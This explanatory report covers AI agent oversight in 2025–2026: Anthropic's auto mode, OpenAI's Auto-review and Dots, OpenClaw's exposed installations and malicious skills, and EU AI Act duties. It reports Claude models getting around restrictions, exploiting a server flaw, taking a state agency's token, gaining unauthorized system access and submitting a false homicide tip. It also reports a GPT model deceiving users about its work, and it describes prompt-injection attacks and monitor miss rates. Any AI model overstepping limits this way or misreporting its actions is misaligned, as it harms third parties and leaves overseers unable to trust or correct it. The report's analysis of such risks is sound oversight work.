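The testers, though, worked in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, and someone responsible for a company's customer database might read more carefully. The commands were also "clearly dangerous", which probably made them easier for auto mode than the 52 real cases, where the danger often depended on what the user had meant. Anthropic ran the comparison and had a commercial interest in the result. It says business-plan customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, and it wants to sell models that work unattended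 for hours.

Even so, a person would have to catch more than 89% of these commands to do better than auto mode, or more than 83% if the earlier results on real cases are a better guide. Some careful programmers may manage that for ten prompts, but few are likely to keep it up for 200.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked for damage in actual use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, scoring how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it. A severity score of 7 out of 10 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions.

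These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not give the risk in an ordinary session. Flagging could also distort the comparison if the safety systems flag many auto mode sessions in which the check stopped the harmful action. Those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage even if it prevented no more harm overall. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. The result fits the experiment but is much weaker evidence that auto mode caused the difference.

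Anthropic brought in two outside groups to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote synthetic attacks. The check missed 12% of them in the first round and 7% in the second, after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic had never seen some of the second-round attacks, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its equivalent check. But even with no check, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts, so nearly all of their resistance in this test came from the models rather than from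 auto mode.

Anthropic did much worse in an independent test. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a researcher got Claude Code to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time, and that Anthropic said the product was working as designed. A perfect score on one set of attacks evidently does not reliably predict how an agent will do on another.

Other complaints concern which actions the check blocks. In *The Wrong Watschenbaum*, Maier (2026) describes Claude's controls blocking a harmless command to save his work to a project's history, and says they ignored a greater danger, that unfinished drafts would leak to the cloud. This is one user's experience, but at Anthropic's own rate of 0.4%, someone whose agent takes 250 actions a day would see about one wrongful block a day.

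### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex, called Auto-review, in late April 2026, about a month after Anthropic's preview. Until then, Codex users had to choose between a default mode and Full Access. In the default mode, Codex could work freely inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer that limits which files an agent can change and whether it can reach the network. It had to ask for approval before doing anything outside the sandbox, and it asked often. Full Access removed both the prompts and the sandbox.

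Auto-review sends those requests to a second agent. As OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains, the file and network limits stay the same, and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Rejected, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
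| Rejected, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three. OpenAI says interruptions fell by a factor of roughly 200 across its internal use.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. It rejected 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, close to the 89% Anthropic reports from its experiment, though the tests differ too much to rank the results. It stopped 99.3% of prompt injections meant to run an attacker's code or send data out. When OpenAI included attacks that deleted or altered data, the rate fell to 90.2%. The company says most of the additional misses were not serious.

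Trębacz and colleagues give the same reasons as Anthropic for replacing the prompts: users tire of them, approve things they don't understand, or switch to Full Access. Both products may be responses to that behaviour, and the month between them is too short to show that OpenAI copied Anthropic.

OpenAI kept more of the old protection, because its sandbox applies fixed limits whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic treats its own sandbox as a separate option, and says it takes a lot of upkeep and fails when a task needs the network. OpenAI also says that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security. Its testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and the company doesn't expect this kind of system ever to offer certainty.

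### Claude's actions on real websites

Both products depend on the agent accepting a refusal. When the check blocks an action, the agent is supposed to look for a safer way to do the task, which is similar to looking for a way around the block. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had repeatedly looked for ways around such blocks.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to escape limits on what it could fetch. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. In one case, during a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state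 agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying.

Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip claiming that it might have seen someone matching the description, although the page gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

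The site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September and told the police in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it said that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators.

Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal real-world impact. It considered them much less severe than four earlier incidents, covered in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems. Those incidents happened during tests in which Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

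Anthropic attributed most of the October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip seems different, since Claude was apparently just producing example content. After these findings, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (Rijo, 2026). Access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It has also built tools that blocked every case in the report when tested, though it already knew about those cases when it ran the tests.

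The findings show how much work an automated check may have to do, but they don't measure how well auto mode works for customers, because most came from Anthropic's own tests. Persistence was a known problem when Anthropic built auto mode. The company's incident log already included a case in which an agent met a login error and began searching for other credentials without asking.

### Are the labs normalizing deviance?

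By December 2025, before auto mode existed, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had applied Diane Vaughan's term to AI companies in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He argues that language models are unreliable and that the systems around them should treat them as untrusted. The large companies acknowledge this when they warn about prompt injection and data leaks. But competition pushes them to release agents anyway, and they treat the absence of successful attacks as proof of security, according to daily.dev's summary of the post. Each month without a disaster makes it easier to do without sandboxes and human oversight. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm.

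Anthropic's case for the new default amounts to a reply to Rehberger, whom the August announcement doesn't mention. The company argues that auto mode should be compared with what users actually do. Because people approve nearly everything or switch the prompts off, it says, the old safeguard gave little protection in practice, and auto mode is safer.

Anthropic has the stronger case on replacing the prompts. Unlike NASA with the O-rings, it measured the old safeguard, found it weak, and replaced it with one that did better in every comparison Anthropic published. But the change may do little for the quarter of sessions that had started with no checks, because users who had set their own default keep it unless they agree to switch.

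Rehberger's argument is stronger against what the change makes possible. Auto mode uses one model to guard another, which does not satisfy anyone who thinks models are untrustworthy as a class. It also encourages people to give agents longer and riskier work. In the experiment, testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116, so agents under auto mode could attempt nearly eight times as many before the same number got through. At the 17% miss rate from the 52 real cases, that falls to about five times. Agents that run for hours instead of minutes, for many more users, could attempt enough additional dangerous commands to cancel the improvement.

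Outsiders can't yet tell whether this is happening, because the labs hold nearly all of the data. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but told TechCrunch that it "underscores the need for independent, credible, third-party verification". The figures on auto mode need the same verification.

Anthropic announced the extension of auto mode to most Claude apps 13 days after it disclosed the website incidents, when its own evaluations were still cut off from the live internet or had only just regained access. It said it had used its earlier findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but it gave figures only for Claude Code. Programmers usually keep old versions of their files and can undo a bad edit, but when an app sends an email or submits a form, as Haiku 4.5 did in Philadelphia, the action often can't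 be undone.

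## Always-on personal agents: from OpenClaw to lab products, 2025 to 2026

By the time Anthropic extended auto mode to most of its apps, the hobbyist project OpenClaw had given agents access to many people's email and calendars. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, began it as what he later called a "playground project". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, he says he had wanted a personal assistant since April 2025 and discusses a prototype he built in an hour. Willison (2026) dates the first code to 25 November 2025. Less than three months later, the project had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub.

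Steinberger first called the program Clawdbot, a pun on Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026, then OpenClaw by the end of that week, as it was becoming famous.

### How OpenClaw works

OpenClaw's central program, the Gateway, runs on the user's computer or a rented server and connects a separate AI model to chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, the user's files and online accounts. The model can be a closed one such as Claude or an open-weight one on the user's own machine. By late January 2026, OpenClaw could browse the web, shop, edit files, schedule appointments and send email, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026).

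The Gateway stores conversations and notes as ordinary text files and gives some of them to the model in later sessions so the agent can remember its user. People can extend the agent with add-ons called skills. A skill is mainly a page of instructions for a task, such as summarizing a video, and often contains little or no code. Users share skills on a public marketplace called ClawHub.

OpenClaw responds to messages as a chatbot does, but it also acts on a timer called a heartbeat. OpenClaw's documentation from April 2026 gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour for people who log in with certain Anthropic accounts. At each heartbeat, the Gateway prompts the model to read a short checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. Later versions dropped the checklist file.

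Suppose a consultant has put "look for urgent email" on her checklist. She has also told OpenClaw to send alerts to her WhatsApp, because heartbeat results stay inside the program by default.

1. At 2 p.m. the timer creates an event, and the Gateway puts it in a queue.
2. The Gateway sends the model the checklist, its stored notes about her and, unless she has changed the setting, the conversation so far.
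3. The model asks for new email. The Gateway fetches it using her saved login and adds it to the model's input.
4. An airline has moved her flight tomorrow from 9 a.m. to noon. The model asks for her calendar and finds a client meeting at 1 p.m.
5. The model writes a warning, which the Gateway sends to her phone.
6. She replies, "Ask him if Thursday works." The model writes to the client, and the Gateway sends the email from her account.
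7. The model saves a note about the pending change, so that it can look for the client's answer at a later heartbeat.

If nothing in the inbox had been urgent, the model would have replied with a fixed code word, and the Gateway would have discarded it without disturbing her. *OpenClaw Architecture*, by theagentstack, explains that an agent that acts at three in the morning follows the same steps: a timer creates an event, the model takes a turn, and a tool carries out the action.

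Constant checking can be expensive. The documentation estimates that a heartbeat that includes the full conversation uses about 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day at the default interval. Starting each heartbeat in a fresh session, as Huntley did with his coding loop, cuts this to 2,000–5,000 tokens per heartbeat, or at most 240,000 a day.

In this example the consultant decided what to tell the client, but OpenClaw doesn't require that. If her checklist had included rearranging meetings whenever a flight changed, the agent could have emailed the client at 2 p.m. without asking her. She could write a rule such as "never buy anything without my approval", but the model would follow it usually, not always. To enforce a limit, she would have to restrict the agent's tools or turn on approvals in the settings.

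An attacker could also forge the airline's email and include a prompt injection. Coding agents are vulnerable to prompt injection too, but here the attacker needs only her email address, and the agent can read her mail and write to her clients.

### Exposed installations

OpenClaw has a control page where the owner gives the agent orders. By default, only the computer running OpenClaw can open the page, and the project's documentation recommends an encrypted connection for access from elsewhere. Many people put the page on the open internet instead. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected machines, found 21,639 installations exposed this way on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. The widely repeated figure of more than 21,000 comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*.

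Censys also found that most installations still asked for a token, which works like a password, so an exposed page was not necessarily open to strangers. But Tenable, another security company, reports that SlowMist and other firms found many control pages with no password. Tenable also describes a flaw that let outsiders bypass the login when OpenClaw ran behind a common kind of web server. The 21,639 figure is therefore a count of people who had ignored the recommended set-up, an unknown share of whom had left their agents open to anyone.

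SecurityScorecard later counted 40,214 exposed installations at 28,663 internet addresses and judged 63% of the installations it observed to be vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The company linked 549 of the exposed installations (1.4%) to earlier breaches, but this is weak evidence of attacks through OpenClaw because an address may have been breached before anyone installed the program there. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that researchers confirmed break-ins and takeovers in several countries, which neither company's count could establish.

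Agents whose control page was kept private were also vulnerable. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a survey of the research, reports Oasis Security's finding that a malicious web page could take over an agent on the user's computer during ordinary browsing, without the user installing a browser plug-in or clicking on anything. A researcher at the security company depthfirst separately found a way to combine two weaknesses to run code on someone else's agent.

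Tenable notes that the program stored access keys, user profiles and memories as plain text, so an attacker who could read the files could also use the owner's accounts.

### Malicious add-ons

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, used his own OpenClaw agent to help check every skill on ClawHub, then validated the findings himself. Koi (2026) reported that 341 of the 2,857 skills (about 12%) were malicious, and that 335 of these appeared to come from a single campaign. Most posed as useful tools, such as video summarizers or cryptocurrency trackers. Their instructions required users to first install another program, which stole passwords.

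Other researchers soon published different figures. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the Chinese security company Antiy traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Unit 42, the research group at Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed.

| Original researchers | Date in 2026 | Malicious skills found |
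|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February | 341 of 2,857 (12%) |
| Antiy | 5 February | At least 1,184 |
| Bitdefender | Early February | About 17% of those analysed |
| Koi | 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 (under 8%) |

Antiy's total is higher than the one Koi published 11 days later, so the two companies must have counted differently. By Koi's own figures, which are easier to compare with each other, the number of malicious skills more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share fell because the marketplace grew faster. All of these companies sell security products and gain from alarming results, though Koi published the names of the skills it found, so others can check its findings.

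These percentages also don't measure a user's chance of installing malware. Many of the malicious skills were near-copies of one another with random letters added to the name, and each counts as one listing however few people downloaded it. Choosing a popular skill gave less protection than users might expect, because the attackers had inflated download counts and ratings to make their skills appear above legitimate ones.

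Cisco reported that 26% of about 31,000 skills contained at least one vulnerability. A vulnerability can be an honest mistake, so this figure does not measure how many skills were malicious. It appears to come from an academic study of two marketplaces other than ClawHub.

Attackers risked little by publishing malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* explains that anyone with a week-old account could publish a skill by uploading one text file, and that no marketplace checked publishers' identities. According to Unit 42, an installed skill gets complete control over everything the agent can do, because nothing separates the skill's instructions from the agent's own authority. A phone app, by contrast, normally needs the user's permission to read their contacts.

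ClawHub later displayed the results of three automated scanners for its skills. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested how well this worked. They found that the marketplace had grown from 33,399 skills in March to 65,175 in June, and almost 78% of the June listings had neither a star nor a comment. About 85% of the skills they could read contained text related to a sensitive ability, such as running commands or using passwords. Their detector also counted web addresses, so a match shows only that a skill mentions such an ability.

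The three scanners disagreed about 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 skills they had all checked. To find out which was right, two people with experience in software security reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They judged that 69 deserved a closer look. After weighting the sample, Xiong and Zhang estimated that the best scanner had caught 61% of such skills and the worst 22%.

The reviewers looked for any serious concern, including privacy, so the scanners may do better on outright malware. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly, so the percentages may not hold for the whole marketplace. Even so, a user who relied on a single clean scan would have taken a considerable risk.

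### Official warnings

China responded more forcefully than most countries. Its industry ministry warned about badly configured OpenClaw installations in February 2026, and in March the authorities restricted the software's use in state bodies and banks. Around the same time, local governments, including a district of Shenzhen, offered subsidies to developers who built on it. The restrictions protected government and financial data, while the subsidies were meant to attract start-ups, so the policies conflict less than they appear to.

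Officials had many users to consider. China ranked second to the United States in Censys's January count of installations. At least 30% of the installations Censys found were on Alibaba's cloud service, although Censys warned that some hosts are easier to see than others.

Hong Kong's privacy regulator advised people to give OpenClaw and similar agents as little access as possible. The Dutch data-protection authority warned people against using OpenClaw on machines with sensitive data. Both regulators addressed users because in most cases only users could fix a bad installation. Steinberger could publish a safer version but couldn't make anyone install it. By September he and the other developers had released OpenClaw 2.0, which included security changes, according to InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026). The findings from early 2026 therefore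 may not describe the current program.

### Steinberger joins OpenAI

In mid-February 2026 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had spent the previous week in San Francisco talking to the major labs, which showed him unreleased research. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also approached him personally, according to Fortune (2026). Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month running the project and said he wanted access to OpenAI's "latest toys".

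In his announcement, Steinberger wrote that he could imagine OpenClaw becoming a huge company but didn't want to run one, having already spent 13 years on a business. He wanted to build an agent that "even my mum can use". He said this would take more thought about safety, as well as the newest models.

Altman wrote in a post, quoted by Fortune, that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". According to The Decoder, he also expected the work to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products. OpenAI therefore stated in advance what it wanted Steinberger to build, which is more than companies usually disclose about a hire. But neither man said that OpenAI would use OpenClaw's code or design.

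OpenClaw itself went to a non-profit foundation. Simplify's *OpenClaw Foundation*, a profile on a jobs site, dates the move to 8 July 2026. In its announcement, OpenClaw promises to keep the program open-source and independent, and compares the foundation to Switzerland, as neutral ground where every lab can take part. It names more than a dozen partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Tencent, which assigned full-time staff to the program's security and to ClawHub.

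The foundation is only partly independent of OpenAI. Steinberger, an OpenAI employee, still makes the decisions about OpenClaw, "especially the technical ones", and OpenAI is a major donor. The licence offers better protection than these promises, since anyone unhappy with the foundation can copy the code and continue the project elsewhere. The University of Michigan, the largest donor, also gives the foundation money from outside the industry.

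The same announcement describes Claw Labs, a team Steinberger leads inside OpenAI that works on "shared product improvements". This is the best evidence of a direct route from the hobbyist project into a frontier lab, because the same person is responsible for both and his team's stated purpose is to share work between them. The foundation doesn't name any improvement that has reached an OpenAI product.

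### Moltbook, Muse and Grok Bots

Meta failed to hire Steinberger, but in March 2026 it bought Moltbook, a social network that had grown up around OpenClaw, and Moltbook's two founders joined the company. The site, modelled on Reddit, had launched on 27 January. Its members are AI agents, many of them running on OpenClaw, and thousands were soon posting there. Some of the posts were hostile to humans, but Censys noted that it was unclear how much of the hostility was performance.

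On 8 September Meta released Muse, a personal agent for the American public. Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud and is free for most uses. Meta plans to fund it with a share of the purchases it makes, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes a report by the journalist Casey Newton. Six months would have been long enough for Moltbook's founders to contribute to Muse, but a forum for agents and a personal assistant are quite different products. Buying Moltbook shows Meta's interest in the people and the attention around OpenClaw, and little else.

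xAI also had a personal agent, Grok Bot, before OpenAI released its own on 29 September. Shipper (2026), in *Vibe Check*, a review published that day, could already assume that readers knew OpenClaw, Muse and Grok Bots, and used all three to explain what OpenAI was launching.

### Dots

OpenAI calls its agents Dots. Each one appears in ChatGPT as a fuzzy character that the user can name, and it can also be reached through Slack and Microsoft Teams. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, has its own computer in OpenAI's cloud and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI released Dots first to customers on some of its more expensive plans. Altman said to expect a version for "billions of people someday".

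Like OpenClaw, a Dot remembers its user and continues working between conversations. In the announcement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On AI Agent 'Dots'* (2026), OpenAI promises finished work "sometimes before you even think to ask". When Shipper was changing a flight, his Dot warned him that the new time clashed with a meeting request he hadn't yet read, and the consultant's OpenClaw agent could have done much the same.

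The two agents differ more in how they can act on such a discovery. According to *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026), a Dot with no assigned task can only read the user's connected apps, and can't send messages or change anything. When one early tester forgot to bill a publication, his Dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and waited for his approval before sending it.

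A Dot can do more once it has a task. Actions that might affect an account or share information must pass Auto-review, the automated check that OpenAI also uses in Codex. Dots also ask the user for approval before sensitive actions, and a separate monitor can pause or stop a Dot. These limits still allow actions that other people will notice. Newton's agent, for example, turned down a radio appearance that clashed with his schedule, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered questions from a bookkeeper.

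| | OpenClaw | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The user's computer or a rented server | OpenAI's cloud; also the user's laptop, with permission |
| Who holds the credentials | The user, in plain text in early 2026 | OpenAI's service, through the apps the user connects |
| Who vets add-ons | Automated scanners on ClawHub, then the user | OpenAI, which runs the plugin system |
| What it may do unasked | Anything its tools and settings allow | Read connected apps and prepare work |
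| Who can stop it | The user | The user or OpenAI |

The last row needs a qualification. The developer of a closed model can cut off an OpenClaw agent's access to it, but the user can then switch to another developer's model or an open-weight one and keep the same memories and add-ons.

The first reviews were mixed. Newton found Dots highly capable and easy to use, and preferred them to the other agents he had tried. Shipper used his constantly but thought it too unreliable to recommend, because it lost messages and had frequent trouble with permissions. Sometimes he was unsure which computer the Dot should be working on, and the Dot could not identify it either.

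The choice of model also attracted attention. The day before the launch, OpenAI announced that it was abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. That fault would be especially serious in an agent that works while its owner is asleep, since the owner often has only the agent's report to go on. Altman and other executives assured users that GPT-6 Astra was much better aligned.

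### Did OpenAI copy OpenClaw?

Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 to build personal agents, and seven and a half months later the company released one that resembled his. The timing suggests that OpenClaw influenced the product, but OpenAI had been moving in this direction before he wrote any of OpenClaw's code. In July, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an agent with its own computer and suggested asking it to check a calendar and prepare a briefing on the day's meetings.

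Around the same time, Isa Fulford, who worked on that agent, told Sequoia Capital that users still had to start every task, but that in future an agent should act "without you having to even ask". In September 2025, two months before Steinberger wrote the first code for OpenClaw, OpenAI released Pulse, a ChatGPT feature that did research overnight and presented the results in the morning.

OpenAI therefore didn't need OpenClaw to think of an agent that acts unprompted. It had also already used Auto-review, one of the safeguards in Dots, in an earlier product described in The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job*. OpenAI doesn't appear to have credited OpenClaw when it launched Dots, and *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) presented Dots as an answer to Meta.

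OpenClaw probably had more influence on OpenAI's priorities. Pulse could only deliver information, whereas OpenClaw showed that hundreds of thousands of people were interested in an agent that could also act, and that some would accept serious security risks to have one. OpenAI then hired OpenClaw's creator, Steinberger, and gave him a team. His experience very likely affected Dots, but nobody outside the company can say which features.

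Microsoft's use of OpenClaw is a better-documented case of absorption. According to the foundation, Microsoft Scout, a set of always-on agents for businesses, runs on OpenClaw's technology, and Microsoft sends improvements back to the project. Nvidia's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open models and a protective layer of software. Both companies kept the hobbyists' program but also filtered it by adding security controls.

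Whether or not Dots was derived from OpenClaw, it is a restricted version of what OpenClaw users were already doing. It has memory, connects to chat apps and works unprompted, but it lacks OpenClaw's freedom to act on its own initiative and the marketplace where a week-old account could publish to everyone. OpenAI also normalized letting an agent look through people's email without a specific request by selling this as a convenience.

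These limits deal with several of the problems researchers found in early 2026. A Dot's owner can't accidentally put its control page on the internet, and OpenAI can repair a flaw for every customer at once. Prompt injection remains a problem because a Dot still has to read messages from strangers. OpenAI tells users to review important work.

Dot users give up some control in return. The foundation's slogan is "Your agent, your machine, your rules", and none of the three is fully true of a Dot. OpenClaw's users can inspect its code, change its model and keep their files on their own computers, though anything they send to a closed model still leaves those computers. A Dot's owner has to trust OpenAI with access to every connected account, and a serious breach at OpenAI could affect far more people than a breach of one badly configured home computer.

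## What governments regulate, and what falls outside, 2023 to 2026

Regulators could do little about insecure OpenClaw installations except warn the people running them. General AI law is similarly hard to apply to other hobbyist practices, because lawmakers wrote most of it for companies that train very large models. A volunteer who alters such a model at home usually has no duties under it.

Between training and use, a model may pass from its developer to someone who modifies it, a host that stores it and a company that runs it for customers. The table shows who has duties under the main rules.

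| Rule | Developer | Modifier | Host | Company serving the model | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, with fewer duties for some open-source models | Only after very heavy retraining | No | Rarely | No |
| EU AI Act, transparency and "nudification" rules | If it offers a finished system | If they offer a finished system | Not directly | Yes | Only in professional use |
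| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations | Only if they use that much themselves | No | No | No |
| US executive order of June 2026 | If it volunteers | No | No | No | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | If it signed | No | No | No | No |
| Hugging Face's terms after eSafety's warnings | If it uploads a model | If they upload a model | Must enforce the terms | No | No |

Of these, only Hugging Face's terms impose a duty on an ordinary volunteer who uploads an altered model. Separate laws on intimate images also apply to individuals.

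### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give information about their models to companies that build on them. Providers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

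As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission follows them when enforcing the EU AI Act.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

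Developers may estimate total training computing from the hours their chips ran. OpenAI's model card gives 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the larger gpt-oss model. If each chip ran at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, as the Commission assumes in one of its examples, the total is about 3.7×10²⁴ operations. OpenAI may have to add the computing it used to generate training data. Even so, the model could well be below Europe's automatic threshold, though OpenAI considered it worth attacking to find its worst-case risks. A small model distilled from a very large one can also stay below the threshold, because the developer need not count the computing used to train the larger model.

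Providers of open-source models below the systemic-risk threshold are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a training summary. To qualify, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider can't charge for the model. A licence that requires extra permission above a certain number of users doesn't qualify. Meta's Llama licence has such a clause for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Any exemption would depend on that licence's terms.

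Uploading a model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market, and the European Commission treats the uploader, not the host, as the provider. But the EU AI Act defines supply to the market as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. A volunteer who trains a model and gives it away might therefore not be a provider, although someone who uses a free model to promote a business probably would be.

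### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Most hobbyists alter models that someone else trained. Under the 2025 guidelines, a person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's numerical indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

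Suppose a company trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. For ordinary language models, the Commission accepts a standard approximation of the number of operations, C:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 arises because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model processes text, and about four more when the training software calculates how to correct the model.

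| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8×10⁹) × (15×10¹²) | 7.2×10²³ |
| One-third line | 7.2×10²³ ÷ 3 | 2.4×10²³ |
| Fine-tune on 100 million tokens | 6 × (8×10⁹) × (1×10⁸) | 4.8×10¹⁸ |

The fine-tune would need 50,000 times as much compute to make the volunteer a provider. At the chip speed used for gpt-oss, a single H100 would finish the fine-tune in less than three hours but take about 15 years to reach the provider threshold. To reach it, the volunteer would need 5 trillion tokens of training text, a third of what the company used.

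Many hobbyists use even less compute than this. LoRA needs fewer operations because it doesn't calculate updates for the frozen weights. The automated tool that removes refusals edits weights directly, without fine-tuning, so the formula gives zero.

A modifier who doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took uses a third of the general threshold instead, which is 3.3×10²² operations, or 3.3×10²⁴ if the original poses systemic risk. The lower figure is about 7,000 times the computing used for the example fine-tune. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and even then they need to document only their own changes.

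The amount of computing used is a reasonable measure of how much a model has learned, but a poor one of how much safer or more dangerous someone has made it. The one-third figure is only an indicator, and removing a model's refusals could still count as a significant change in systemic risk under the Commission's broader test. The Commission could therefore in principle treat someone who removes refusals as a provider, though nothing suggests that it plans to.

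The Commission justifies the line partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of small ones, including the removal of refusals, which volunteers have been doing publicly since 2023. The developer of a systemic-risk model therefore has a reason to run the kind of worst-case test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. But the duty to assess systemic risk doesn't apply below 10²⁵ operations, so these rules don't require anyone to assess an uncensored version of the 8-billion-parameter model.

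When someone merges several models by combining their weights, the Commission's method for measuring systemic risk includes the computing used to train all of them. Three separately trained models of 4×10²⁴ operations each would add up to 1.2×10²⁵, which is over the threshold, even if the merge itself took minutes on a home computer. But hobbyists usually merge fine-tunes of a single base model, and it is unclear from the passage on merging whether the base model's computing counts once or several times.

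### What changed in Europe in 2026

The one-third threshold stayed in place through 2026, and enforcement began. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a recall, but that would not affect copies people had already downloaded. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

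A law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and policing, to December 2027 or later. It also added the ban on nudification systems. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists no change to the computing thresholds.

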